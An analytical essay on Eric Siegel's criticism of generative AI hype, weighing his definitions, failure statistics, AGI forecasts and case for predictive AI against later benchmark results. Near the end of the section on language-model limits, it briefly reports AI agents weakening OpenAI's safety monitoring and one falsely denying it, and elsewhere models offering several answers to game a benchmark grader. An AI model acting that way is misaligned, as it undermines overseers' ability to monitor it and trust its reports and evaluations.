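# Eric Siegel's skepticism about generative AI and large language model hype

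## Who is Eric Siegel, and what was the first objection to the ChatGPT boom?

Eric Siegel is a machine learning consultant, author and conference organiser who once taught computer science at Columbia University. Machine learning (ML) is software that finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases. Siegel has worked in the field for more than thirty years, most of them spent trying to get companies to use it. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, he has also steadily criticised the excitement over generative AI, which is machine learning that produces text, images, code or other content. He finds the technology remarkable but objects that its promoters promise far more than it can deliver, and that these promises draw money and attention away from duller uses of machine learning that are already profitable. In an early version of this complaint, published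 in *Harvard Business Review* in June 2023, he argued that companies should stop calling their machine learning projects "AI".

### Two decades of selling prediction

Siegel earned his doctorate at Columbia in 1997 and stayed as an assistant professor until 2001. He began as a language researcher, and the curriculum vitae in Siegel (2022) lists several publications on teaching programs to classify verbs. Even with that background, he did not foresee how fluent language models would become. On BRITE Ideas' *Don't lose the AI predictive forest for the genAI trees*, a 2024 Columbia Business School podcast, he recalled leaving his research group convinced that language was "all edge cases" and that computers would never handle it fluently.

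In 2003, after a few years in start-ups, Siegel became a consultant in San Francisco. Executives turned him away when he said "machine learning", so he switched to a newer buzzword, "predictive analytics". He tells this story in the preface to his second book, reprinted in his trade publication, Machine Learning Times, as *A Brief History of Why Machine Learning Projects Stall*. In 2009 he founded a conference series called Predictive Analytics World, which has since become Machine Learning Week. He also wrote *Predictive Analytics: The Power to Predict Who Will Click, Buy, Lie, or Die* (2013), which became course reading at hundreds of universities.

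Siegel developed bizML, a six-step procedure for running machine learning projects, during a one-year post at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business from 2022 to 2023. He describes the procedure in *The AI Playbook* (2024). He was still writing a column for *Forbes* in late November 2026, and he is co-founder and chief executive of Gooder AI. In a 2024 Deloitte interview, *Ignite your AI curiosity with Eric Siegel, PhD*, he said the company's software translates a predictive model's technical scores into profit and savings so that a manager can decide whether to use the model.

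Siegel earns his living from predictive AI, and did so for two decades when the field went by other names. His consultancy, conference, paid course, books and company all do better when businesses build predictive models. In 2010, IBM sponsored his white paper "Seven Reasons You Need Predictive Analytics Today". He therefore has a financial interest in telling companies to put at least as much money into predictive projects as into generative ones.

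He is open about some of this. In *Predictive AI Thrives, Despite GenAI Stealing The Spotlight*, a *Forbes* column, Siegel (2026) discloses that he owns part of Machine Learning Week and receives an honorarium for chairing it. He also uses the conference's programme, where the projects divide roughly evenly, as evidence that companies adopt predictive AI about as often as generative AI. He says the programme reflects the submissions, which he sought widely. But a conference that began as Predictive Analytics World will attract people who do predictive analytics, so adoption could still be very uneven in the rest of the economy.

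None of this makes him wrong. Long before ChatGPT gave predictive models a rival, he was saying that they were profitable, and anyone can check his arguments and arithmetic without trusting him. His claims about what the market is doing and which technology earns more deserve less weight, because the figures come from his own events or clients. He often admits that most predictive projects fail, but this is less of a concession than it sounds, because *The AI Playbook* and Gooder AI are both offered as remedies.

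### Four terms, and what separates them

A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face relies on machine learning. The software has learned from many example photographs how to tell one face from another.

Siegel uses the term "predictive AI" for machine learning that scores individual cases, such as customers or transactions, so that an organisation can decide how to treat each one. When a bank blocks a card payment that looks like fraud, such a model has usually given the payment a high score. The score is a probability, and the bank chooses how high it must be before it acts.

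A program that draws a birthday card from a one-line description is an example of generative AI. A large language model (LLM) learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are based on LLMs. When someone asks ChatGPT for a letter to their landlord, the model builds it piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the words before it.

Siegel stresses that predictive and generative AI both make predictions. In a February 2024 interview (Roell, *The best books on Machine Learning*), he explained that their core technology is broadly the same, with one predicting which customer will leave and the other which word should come next. He told Deloitte that the two are categories of use more than types of machine learning. By that definition, a language model that uses customers' emails to score their chance of cancelling is doing predictive AI, whatever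 it was first built for.

If predictive and generative AI are categories of use, Siegel's later arguments for predictive AI support a kind of project, and they don't show that today's predictive algorithms will remain the best tool for it. He partly concedes this in the FAQ to *The AI Playbook* published by Predictive Analytics World, where he writes that generative AI could beat older methods in some arenas. But in the same answer he treats predictive AI as another name for "classical ML", which is a family of techniques. Other writers define the categories by technique from the start. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When to Use GenAI Versus Predictive AI* equates predictive AI with machine learning and deep learning tools, which is awkward because language models also use deep learning. Siegel's definition by use is better, provided he applies it consistently.

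### Does "AI" mean anything?

Before ChatGPT existed, Siegel called coverage of AI "bogus" in *Scientific American*, objecting to claims that machine learning could predict a person's sexuality or detect psychosis.

In *The AI Hype Cycle Is Distracting Companies* (*Harvard Business Review*, June 2023), Siegel turns from journalists to the industry's own vocabulary. He begins by arguing that "AI" either means artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do any intellectual task a human can, or means nothing definite. He rejects three other definitions. Defining AI as machines that show intelligence is circular. Defining it by its methods fails because a program can use a method such as speech recognition without anyone thinking it intelligent. The Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in a typed conversation, is a moving target because people learn to spot the tricks,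 and passing it has little practical use.

The remaining option is to define AI by task, as software that does what used to require a person, such as playing chess. Siegel objects that once a machine can do a task, people stop regarding the task as a sign of intelligence, so no software ever meets the definition. Computer scientists call this the AI effect. The only workable definition is AGI, because engineers could in principle test for it. Siegel imagines a benchmark of a million tasks, including running a Fortune 500 company at a profit from a one-paragraph brief.

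The objections to the individual definitions are mostly fair, and the dispute is as old as the field. In *Machine Learning Has an AI Problem*, a sympathetic response to the article, Wladawsky-Berger recalls that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the most prominent participants at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, disliked the name "artificial intelligence" and proposed "complex information processing" instead.

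Still, the conclusion is too strong. Siegel argues that engineers cannot pursue a goal they cannot define, but people building a fraud detector are trying to catch more fraud with fewer false alarms, and they can measure that without defining "AI". Similarly, doctors can tell that a patient's blood pressure has come down without agreeing on a definition of health. Usage has also changed since 2023. In the February 2026 column, Siegel observed that "AI" in general use has come to mean generative AI. People therefore came to use the term for systems that already worked, rather than for AGI or for nothing in particular, which is the opposite of what the AI effect would lead one to expect.

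### From the label to the failed project

The rest of the argument relies on weaker assumptions than the dilemma does. Siegel next argues that the term "AI," even if vague, suggests human-level ability. If a model that identifies customers likely to cancel is called "AI," buyers will expect too much of it.

Some experimental evidence now supports this. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) reports a placebo study built on Fitts' law, a formula for how long people take to move a pointer to a target. Calling a product "AI-assisted" could raise users' expectations without giving them any functional benefit. The researchers also suspect, but have not shown, that people who know little about AI are easier to mislead, and many executives would fall into that group. But the participants were using an interface, not approving a budget, and their inflated expectations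 did not change their results.

The third step, and the one that matters to a business, is that inflated expectations help to sink projects. Siegel writes that the "AI" label contributes to a high failure rate, and later in the article that it "dead-ends projects left and right", but he gives no data for either statement. He doesn't compare projects sold as AI with similar projects sold as ML, or cite a project that failed because of its name. In the text that Machine Learning Times reprinted in full, he names a different main cause, that projects lack a clear focus on how they will improve the business. He argues that the label makes this worse, which is plausible but a good deal weaker than what the opening of the article suggests.

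Siegel explained failure in similar terms elsewhere. When the interviewer in Fast Company's *Today's AI won't radically transform society, but it's already reshaping business* asked why so many projects fail, he blamed the gap between data scientists, who report on a model in technical measures, and managers, who want to know how much money it will save. He mentioned hype only at the end of his answer, saying that it lets a company kill a project quietly. A year after the *Harvard Business Review* article, in Machine Learning Times' *The 3 Things You Need To Know About Predictive AI* (2024), he attributed most failures to a lack of deep collaboration with the business side and did not list the word "AI" among the causes.

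The preface to *The AI Playbook* is even harder to reconcile with the 2023 argument. The hype Siegel blames there is about machine learning (ML), under that name. He writes that ML has become too hot for its own good, and describes an "ML fallacy", the belief that a model is valuable simply because the algorithm works. If the term "ML" can encourage the same illusion as "AI", replacing one label with the other will not dispel it.

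Independent research on failed projects supports the diagnosis in his book better than the one in his article. That deployment is difficult is clear enough. Stackpole, in *The AI Playbook*, a piece for MIT's business school, cites a survey by the consultancy Rexer Analytics in which only 22 percent of data scientists said their new initiatives usually reach deployment, meaning daily use that changes what the organisation does. On the reasons, the fullest inquiry is RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, for which the research institute interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers. Their leading explanation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail*, was that the people with a stake in a project had different goals for it. (The 80 percent in that headline is a figure RAND cited from other research. It did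 not come out of the interviews.)

Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* describes a closer study of one firm, a multinational fashion company. Three researchers spent October 2019 to December 2023 alongside its software developers, and they too found the trouble in early dealings between developers and other staff.

One finding is compatible with Siegel's version. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* lists "people misunderstanding what's possible" among the causes RAND's interviewees gave. A manager who takes "AI" to mean a machine that thinks might well ask for the wrong project, which would lead to misaligned goals. But a manager could also get that idea from a vendor's demonstration or the evening news. The evidence shows that misunderstanding does damage, but not how much of the misunderstanding comes from the word "AI".

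Siegel also leaves out the benefits of the label. A fashionable name gets a project a hearing and often a budget, as Siegel should know, since executives turned him away for saying "machine learning". Wladawsky-Berger's comparison with the dot-com years is useful here, though he draws a different lesson from it. He ran IBM's Internet division in the 1990s, when he and his colleagues sold an incremental strategy of connecting a company's existing databases to the web. They called it "e-business", so a buzzword can evidently go together with a modest, well-planned project.

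### From "ML" to "predictive AI"

In 2023, Siegel advised people not to buy or sell "AI", and to call a technology machine learning if that is what it consists of. Periods of disillusionment, or "AI winters", have followed earlier booms, and he also feared that the next one would discredit useful machine learning along with the myths. He opened one part of the article with a June 2022 forecast by the data scientist Usama Fayyad of a third AI winter within five years. The forecast runs until June 2027, and no winter had arrived by December 2026.

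Siegel did not follow his own remedy. His February 2024 book has "AI" in its title, as does the name of the company he co-founded around the year the article appeared. In his author's note, which OverDrive (2024) reproduces, he described the book's subject as "predictive AI or predictive analytics", and by summer 2024 he was using "predictive AI" in the headline of his *Forbes* column.

He has explained the change briefly and in practical terms. He said in SAP's *A playbook for machine learning projects that work* that the book's title had to reach readers through terminology they already knew. He told Deloitte that one could call the field predictive AI "now, to differentiate it from generative". A note on the August 2026 reprint of the preface says only that the term has recently become the more common one. None of these reasons addresses the 2023 objection that any label containing "AI"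 promises too much. They suggest that his problem had changed. Once most people took "AI" to mean chatbots, a fraud model was more likely to be left out of discussions of AI spending than to raise wild hopes, so a consultant in predictive models had good reason to use the word again.

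## What does Siegel say language models cannot do, and has that held up?

Siegel admires large language models but questions how much work people can safely hand over to them. In *Panic Over DeepSeek Exposes AI's Weak Foundation On Hype*, an early 2025 column in Machine Learning Times, he describes himself as "slackjawed and gobsmacked" by them. He also accepts that they have captured some of the meaning of words and sentences.

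### Drafts, but not whole jobs

In a 2024 video for the website Big Think, Siegel recommends language models for writing first drafts, such as of a letter or a syllabus. He is a little more generous in *Our Last Hope Before The AI Bubble Detonates*, published in Machine Learning Times in late 2025. There he writes that they can often reliably handle a conversation that draws on ten or fifteen pages of background.

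Beyond that, Siegel expects failures to multiply as the job gets bigger. "You have to proofread everything that it gives you," he says in the video. An impressive demonstration can become too unreliable to launch if a company expands the model's reference material from ten pages to a few dozen documents, gives it access to data that only some customers may see, or lets it make purchases and change bookings. Besides hallucinating, which means presenting a false statement as fact, a bot meant for healthcare administration may start giving personal finance advice, or an assistant may buy the wrong product. Siegel therefore thinks it is unrealistic to expect a language model to replace a whole customer service team, do a data scientist's entire job or make a company's executive decisions.

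His explanation in the video is that a model works one word at a time and so is often correct "only as a side effect". This is hard to reconcile with the DeepSeek column, where he says that nobody can see much inside these networks and that we can only judge them by testing their behaviour. If so, we have to test models to find out how often they are correct.

The claim about scope has a firmer basis, though Siegel doesn't spell it out. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, cite a formula from a lecture by one of their co-authors, the AI researcher Yann LeCun:

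P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Here *e* is the chance of a mistake at each step and *n* is the number of steps. If *e* is 5 percent, a ten-step task comes out right about 60 percent of the time and a fifty-step task about 8 percent. But the formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that nothing corrects them. A system that runs its own code, sees the error message and tries again will do better.

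### More humanlike, less autonomous

Siegel's *The AI Paradox* (Machine Learning Times, early 2026) proposes judging AI by its autonomy, meaning how much work it can do without human involvement. He argues that nobody can measure "intelligence", but anyone can see whether a system needs supervision. By this standard he ranks generative AI below predictive AI. Because a chatbot seems human, people use it for human work, such as giving strategic advice or writing code, where mistakes matter and somebody has to check each output. Predictive models are used for more modest tasks, such as allowing or blocking card payments and picking advertisements, and nobody reviews each decision.

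The paradox has more to do with the tasks than with the technology. Siegel says that predictive AI takes on functions that are "more forgiving", and a badly chosen advertisement does little harm. People are still involved when predictive models take on less forgiving tasks. In Siegel's video, one model picks out hospital patients for another look before discharge, and another tells New York's fire department which buildings to inspect. Both models produce a list, and people do the rest. Siegel allows for this by saying that no human is involved in "those specific decision-making steps", but the same is true of a language model that sorts incoming email.

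The answer also depends on how one measures automation. Suppose a language model does a job that would take a person two hours, and someone then spends ten minutes checking the result. The model has automated most of the work, though Siegel would be right to say that it still needs a human in the loop.

### The promise of AGI

Siegel rejects the claim that AGI, a machine able to do almost everything humans can, is close at hand. He objected to it in an April 2024 *Forbes* column, which Machine Learning Times reprinted as *Elon Musk Predicts Artificial General Intelligence In 2 Years* (2024). Musk had predicted that AI "smarter than the smartest human" would probably arrive "next year, within two years", as Tangermann reported in *Elon Musk Says That Within Two Years…*. By the end of 2025 Musk was forecasting AGI for 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025). Siegel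 was right about Musk's April 2024 forecast, since two years passed without a machine that could do whatever people can.

Siegel wrote the DeepSeek column after news that a Chinese company had built a model to rival the leading American ones at far lower cost. He thought the panic was misplaced because it assumed that language models would lead to AGI and that the race therefore mattered enormously. He put the burden of proof on those who say AGI is near, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had written that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. The writer Cal Newport later agreed that this prediction had failed. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, he writes that agents had become adept at programming, but that the skill had not spread to other work as the industry expected.

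Siegel suggested that success on a representative 10,000 of the million tasks in his imagined benchmark might show progress towards AGI, but said existing tests "don't make a dent". Tests now make a small dent. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a set of leaderboards from a company that builds tests and sells training data, lists a best score of 88.3 percent in November 2026 on GDPval, which covers work from 44 occupations. But GDPval has only 213 public tasks, and none of them resembles Siegel's harder examples, such as running a large company for years.

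Later in 2025 he turned to "agentic AI", the industry's name for systems built on language models that are meant to carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In Machine Learning Times' *Agentic AI Is The New Vaporware*, he argues that the term describes neither a new technique nor a new goal, since people have always built machines to automate work. He cites research by Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon in which the best systems failed at 43 percent of modest web tasks, such as finding a *Guardian* article about renewable energy. A follow-up, Machine Learning Times' *The Agentic AI Hype Cycle Is Out Of Control*, calls it "implausible" that significant new levels of autonomy will arrive soon and warns that disappointment could help bring on another AI winter.

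Companies have released agents, so they are not vaporware, which is a product announced but never delivered, though Siegel is right that the goal is old. On BrowseComp, which requires a system to find obscure facts online, Mercor lists a best score of 95.7 percent. The best score on Mercor's own extended version of the test is 73 percent, so the public score may overstate what the models can do, but either score is much higher than I would expect from a system that cannot find a newspaper article.

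Siegel also comes closest in the vaporware column to discussing whether AI could be dangerous in its own right. He quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who fears that AI will one day be able to commit "its own dangerous acts", and dismisses such fears as a "ghost story" that credits machines with a will. He doesn't estimate the risk of human extinction, and his argument doesn't address systems that do harm without having a will.

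In the bubble column, Siegel treats talk of AGI as enough to show that AI is in a bubble, with no need to examine valuations or revenues. It isn't enough, because a bubble depends on prices, and AI companies could be worth what investors pay for them without ever building an artificial human.

### Is AGI infeasible?

The headline of a 2026 Machine Learning Times column, *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, is stronger than Siegel's usual claim. He tells students in Big Think's *Look Past AI Hype*, "I'm not saying that it's theoretically impossible," and in the column on the AI paradox he says only that AGI isn't feasible for the foreseeable future.

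The paper he was discussing, by Goldfeder, LeCun and two others, doesn't support the headline either, at least on Siegel's definition of AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues judge definitions of AGI by whether they are feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They call it infeasible to build a system that is good at everything a computer could in principle do, because finite resources spread over endless tasks leave almost nothing for each. Their main objection to definitions based on human ability is that it is inconsistent to call that ability "general", since humans are specialists too, good at what evolution required of them and poor at chess by a computer's standards. This is an objection to the word "general", and it doesn't show that a machine able to do what people do is out of reach. The goal they propose instead, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is at least as ambitious, since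 it means a system that can learn to beat humans at any task humans can do.

Siegel called the paper "a net positive" because it favours building for one task at a time and because researchers can measure how quickly a system adapts to a new task. But he joked that the new term was still Kool-Aid, only "healthier, organic, sugar-free". He thought the words "superhuman" and "intelligence" would feed the same science-fiction hopes as before, and he noted that LeCun's new start-up had just raised $1 billion.

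Siegel's complaint that the definition of AGI keeps changing is stronger, because a forecaster can meet almost any deadline with a vague enough definition. In his 2026 Machine Learning Times article *Incoherent AGI Hype Spurs An Industrywide Pivot To Hybrid AI*, he objects to a forecast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, which expected AGI in 2026 but defined it as "the ability to figure things out".

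### Three failure rates

Arguments that language models are unreliable rely heavily on three figures. One is that legal research tools hallucinate at least one time in six, which comes from the headline of Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024). The figure is based on a preregistered test of products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which had advertised their tools as avoiding hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reports that the tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time, less than the general-purpose model GPT-4. These rates are for the researchers' benchmark questions and may not match those in everyday legal work. As The Decoder explains, the count also includes answers that stated the law correctly but cited a source that didn't support it. Counting them is reasonable, since a lawyer needs the source, but it makes the measure broader than fabrication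 alone. The figure is also old, and an April 2026 reassessment, LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), notes that the study seems to cover earlier versions of the products.

Siegel takes the second figure, that 95 percent of generative AI pilots fail to reach production, from a widely publicised MIT report. In the bubble column, he lists things that go wrong with language models and then introduces the figure with "accordingly", as if those faults explained it, but he offers no evidence that they do. Companies abandon pilots for many reasons, and some of the 95 percent presumably failed because of the same gap between data scientists and managers that Siegel blames for failed predictive projects. The one line he quotes from the report credits successful organisations with building systems that "learn from feedback", which depends as much on the company as on the model.

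The third figure appears in *Hybrid AI Emerges To Tame LLMs* (Machine Learning Times, 2026), where Siegel reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the best system in a study by Mercor, succeeded at only 24 percent of the tasks. His example is working out one company's price-to-earnings ratio from two named sources. The figure is correct, but the example makes the test look much easier than it was. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, say they chose to print that task because it was short. Their 480 tasks came from investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, who estimated that an average one would take a professional 1.8 hours. The system had to find what it needed among about 166 files, and it passed only if its work met every criterion.

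The same paper has a more telling result that Siegel did not use. Vidgen and colleagues ran each task eight times. Gemini 3 Flash passed 36.7 percent of the tasks at least once but only 13.4 percent on all eight attempts, so it often failed tasks it was able to complete.

The 24 percent figure was soon out of date. Mercor later reported 49.6 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in September 2026 it revised the test, partly because some models had learned to offer several answers in case one was right. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller set of 240 tasks, each with one correct answer that the system can find in the files, and a grader that gives no credit for hedging. By late November, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 84.2 percent. Clearer tasks raised scores, so this result isn't directly comparable with the original 24 percent, but the improvement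 is still very large.

### Able, but not yet dependable

In the vaporware column, Siegel predicted that the limit on how much human work machines can fully automate would "continue to only very slowly budge". The Remote Labor Index is a fair test of this because it measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video production, at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent, as Marketing AI Institute's *New Benchmark Shows AI Agents Perform Poorly When Automating Real Jobs* reported. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a score of 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. That is about a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, much faster than Siegel predicted.

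His figure of ten or fifteen pages looks just as dated. In one long-document test on Mercor's leaderboards, each question comes with about 100,000 tokens of text (very roughly 75,000 words), and the best model answers 87.5 percent of the questions correctly.

Language models now beat people on some clearly specified work. For *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of four tasks from one of Mercor's tests. The accountants averaged about 37 percent, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 got all 20 of its attempts right, each in under ten minutes.

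But 20 attempts can't establish that a system is safe to run unsupervised. In the column on incoherent AGI hype, Siegel says that an error rate of 5 percent or even less can rule out full autonomy in work such as customer service or insurance claims. A system that failed one time in twenty would still get through 20 attempts without a mistake more than a third of the time. When the work is longer or messier than Barton's, failures are easy to find. The table gives the best scores in November 2026 from Mercor's leaderboards, from Anthropic for the Remote Labor Index, and from *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which was designed to test the most valuable kinds of expert work.

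| Test | What the system has to do | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Office tasks in banking, consulting and law | 84.2% |
| APEX-Accounting | Accounting with spreadsheets, PDFs and accounting software | 71.5% |
| τ³-Banking | Customer support governed by 700 policy documents | 59.8% |
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | 41.3% |
| Harvey LAB | Finished legal work, such as memos | 27.4% |
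| GDPx | Expert work in fields such as chip design and finance | 12% |

The banking test comes closest to what Siegel described in 2025, a customer service agent with a large body of documents and the power to act on accounts. The best model fails about four cases in ten. Models are also still inconsistent. Bennett and colleagues found that even the most consistent model in September, GPT-6 Astra, solved only 56.3 percent of the office tasks on all four attempts. Siegel's claims about what language models can do have held up poorly, but his claim that companies can't depend on them unsupervised for ambitious work still holds.

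However, a language model's output no longer needs a human proofreader when it is a proof that a computer can check. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. LeCun's formula doesn't apply to it, because the checker rejects any step that fails. If the formula did apply, and each line had a one-in-a-million chance of an uncorrected mistake, the whole proof would have about one chance in 24 million of being right. People still have to confirm that the theorem it proves is the one they meant.

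Few business tasks come with a checker like that, and writing a letter to an angry customer is one that doesn't. A company also can't rely on an agent's own account of its work. By mid-October 2026, according to *Fortune*, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Later that month, ABC News reported two more, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied doing so.

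## Why does Siegel say predictive AI delivers more business value?

Siegel (2024), in *3 Ways Predictive AI Delivers More Value Than Generative AI*, argues that generative AI gets the headlines while predictive AI delivers more value. He explains why in a late 2025 Machine Learning Times column, *For Managing Business Uncertainty, Predictive AI Eclipses GenAI*. Large companies make millions of small decisions, such as which payments to block and which machine parts to replace, without knowing how each case will turn out, and they do better if they have the odds for each one. Siegel's business case depends on the fact that a predictive model can be wrong about most of the people it picks out and still make money, whereas a chatbot that gives most customers a wrong answer is useless.

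### How a weak prediction makes money

Suppose a company is deciding which customers to send a catalogue. It starts with records of past customers, including what it knew about each one beforehand and whether they later bought something. A learning algorithm looks for patterns that distinguish the buyers, who may have ordered recently or spent more. The resulting model scores each current customer. A manager then picks a threshold, and everyone who scores above it gets a catalogue.

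In a hypothetical example, a company has 100,000 customers, 1 percent of whom would buy if contacted. Each contact costs $2, and each sale earns $100 before that cost.

| Who gets a catalogue | Contacts | Buyers | Cost | Earned from sales | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100,000 | 1,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | −$100,000 |
| A random tenth | 10,000 | 100 | $20,000 | $10,000 | −$10,000 |
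| The top-scoring tenth | 10,000 | 500 | $20,000 | $50,000 | +$30,000 |

Buyers are five times as common in the top-scoring tenth of customers (5 percent) as among all customers (1 percent), so the model has a lift of 5. It is still wrong about 95 percent of the people it selects, but twenty catalogues cost $40 and bring in one $100 sale, and the mailing would break even with a lift of just 2.

Siegel told SAP that accuracy is usually a misleading measure, and the example shows why. A model that predicts nobody will buy is right about 99 percent of customers and earns nothing. If we count everyone in the top tenth as a predicted buyer, the profitable model makes 10,000 mistakes, because 9,500 of the people it picks don't buy and it misses 500 who do. It is only 90 percent accurate, but it earns $30,000.

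The dollar amounts also determine the threshold. A catalogue is worth sending if the customer's chance of buying, multiplied by $100, exceeds $2, so the company should contact anyone whose chance is above 2 percent. In a March 2024 *Forbes* column carried by Predictive Analytics World, Siegel calls choosing this threshold a critical step that companies often overlook.

The example overstates the model's value in one way, because it assumes that none of the 500 buyers would have bought without a catalogue. The customers most likely to buy are often the ones who would have bought anyway. If 300 of the 500 would have done so, the catalogues would add only 200 sales, worth $20,000, and the campaign would just break even. Uplift modelling addresses this problem by predicting how much a contact changes each person's chance of buying. It requires records of similar customers whom the company didn't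 contact, and many companies don't have them. In an editor's note in Predictive Analytics World's *Leading Blogs*, Siegel recommends an article that applies uplift modelling to free-shipping offers.

### Why not ask a language model for the odds?

In the column on uncertainty, Siegel says that generative AI "is not suited" to this work. A predictive project needs a model trained for one company's goal, and the company must decide what to predict, how well the model has to predict it, and what to do with the result. Siegel quotes Razi Raziuddin, chief executive of FeatureByte, who says that language models "weren't designed to analyze large tabular data". FeatureByte uses generative AI to improve predictive AI, so Raziuddin has a commercial interest in this claim. Siegel does think language models can help by writing code for a predictive project, suggesting which facts about a customer to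 use, and explaining the model's decisions to managers.

He also expects predictive AI to last because better algorithms won't remove uncertainty. There is a limit to how well anyone can predict what people, companies and machines will do, so businesses will always need probabilities.

This is a good argument for using odds, but not for using a separate kind of model to produce them. Brown (2026), in *Data Looks Backward*, reports that AI models have probably caught up with the best human forecasters on a public benchmark. Siegel may be right about customers, since ranking 100,000 of them by their purchase records is a different job from putting a probability on a world event. But he is wrong if he means that language models are bad at estimating probabilities in general.

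Siegel's other main reason, from his column on the AI paradox, is that predictive models can run unattended because their tasks are narrower. Narrowness helps, but the catalogue example suggests it matters more that the company knows what each mistake costs. The 9,500 wasted catalogues cost $19,000, and the $30,000 profit already accounts for that. A company can't easily calculate the cost of the mistakes a chatbot might make, such as promising a refund, insulting a customer or revealing someone else's account details.

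### UPS, and the problem of measuring returns

Siegel's case study of the delivery company UPS appeared in *Harvard Data Science Review*, and Machine Learning Times republished it as *To Deploy Machine Learning, You Must Manage Operational Change*. UPS has to start assigning parcels to vans before it knows about every parcel it will deliver the next day, so a predictive model estimates which other deliveries are likely. A second system, ORION, then plans the order of each driver's stops.

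Siegel credits the two systems together with saving 185 million miles of driving and about $350 million a year. But ORION plans routes by searching for an efficient path between addresses, and it doesn't estimate probabilities. By UPS's figures, ORION saves about 100 million miles a year and the earlier parcel-planning technology saves 85 million, so route planning accounts for a little over half of the distance. Its share of the money may be larger, since UPS put the savings from ORION alone at $300 million to $400 million a year. Prediction doesn't account for all of the other 85 million miles either, because the earlier technology also gave staff better tools for planning and loading the vans.

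UPS is therefore good evidence that prediction can be useful in a large operation, but it doesn't show how much the prediction was worth. Company-wide figures have the same problem. According to Fortune (2024), JPMorgan projected $2 billion of "business value" from AI that year. The bank had been building its own models since well before ChatGPT and was also giving a generative tool to 140,000 employees, but the total doesn't separate the value of those models from the value of the tool.

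Siegel's claim that predictive AI is more profitable than generative AI remains unproven. The catalogue arithmetic shows how predictive AI can be profitable, but a proper comparison would require knowing how much more profit companies made with each kind of AI than they would have made without it. Reliable figures of that kind for generative AI are still hard to find in 2026.

### Who is to blame when projects fail?

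The main difficulty for Siegel's argument is that most predictive projects earn nothing because companies never use them. In the Rexer Analytics survey, which Siegel reported on KDnuggets, 22 percent of data scientists said their new projects are usually deployed, while 43 percent said at least four in five are not. Even counting routine updates to models already in use, only 32 percent said their models are usually deployed.

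Siegel blames management for the failure of predictive AI projects. UVA Darden's *Probabilistic Doing* (2023) describes a lecture from that year in which he attributed the failures to the lack of a standard business practice for such projects. In *Predictive AI Usually Fails Because It's Not Usually Valuated*, a narrated version of a *Forbes* column, he says companies scrap most deployments because nobody forecast what they would be worth.

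His remedy is to plan around profit from the start. For the catalogue campaign, the data scientist would show the manager how profit changes as the company contacts more people, and the manager would choose how many to contact. Siegel urged managers to insist on such an estimate in *Why You Must Twist Your Data Scientist's Arm To Estimate AI's Value*, a *Forbes* column from June 2024. The advice is sensible, though his company makes software for producing these estimates.

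Siegel mostly blames the technology when generative projects fail. In the 2026 column on hybrid AI, he wrote that language models have "a deadly reliability problem", and he treated the 95 percent failure rate for generative AI pilots as a consequence of such faults.

The different treatment is partly justified. Banks have relied on fraud models for decades, so when a bank fails to deploy one, it makes sense to look first at how the bank ran the project. A customer service agent that gets four cases in ten wrong would not be safe to leave alone, however well the project was planned. But many pilots test something much less demanding, such as a tool that drafts replies for staff to edit, and these can fail for the same reasons as a predictive project. Perhaps nobody worked out what the tool would save, or the staff it was meant for never wanted it.

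Siegel is also too quick to excuse the predictive models. If there is a ceiling on how well anyone can predict behaviour, some projects will fail because the model can't get far enough above chance. In the catalogue example, a lift of 1.5 in the top tenth would lose $5,000, however well the managers and data scientists worked together. A profit forecast would show this before launch, and the company would be right to cancel. Some of the undeployed projects in the survey may have been cancelled for this reason.

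The profit test works just as well for generative AI. A company can estimate the value of the time a language model saves, then subtract the cost of checking its work and of any undetected mistakes. Siegel's argument would be stronger if he applied this test to both technologies instead of comparing the potential of predictive AI with the failure rate of generative AI.

### The opposite view

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are also known as critics of AI hype, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Siegel. *Narayanan and Kapoor's AI Snake Oil* (Collins, 2026), a review of their 2024 book, sums up their critique of predictive AI as "essentially that it isn't any good". They are much more positive about generative AI.

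One of their objections is that a correct prediction can lead to a bad decision. Researchers once trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. They did die less often in the hospital's records, but only because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger.

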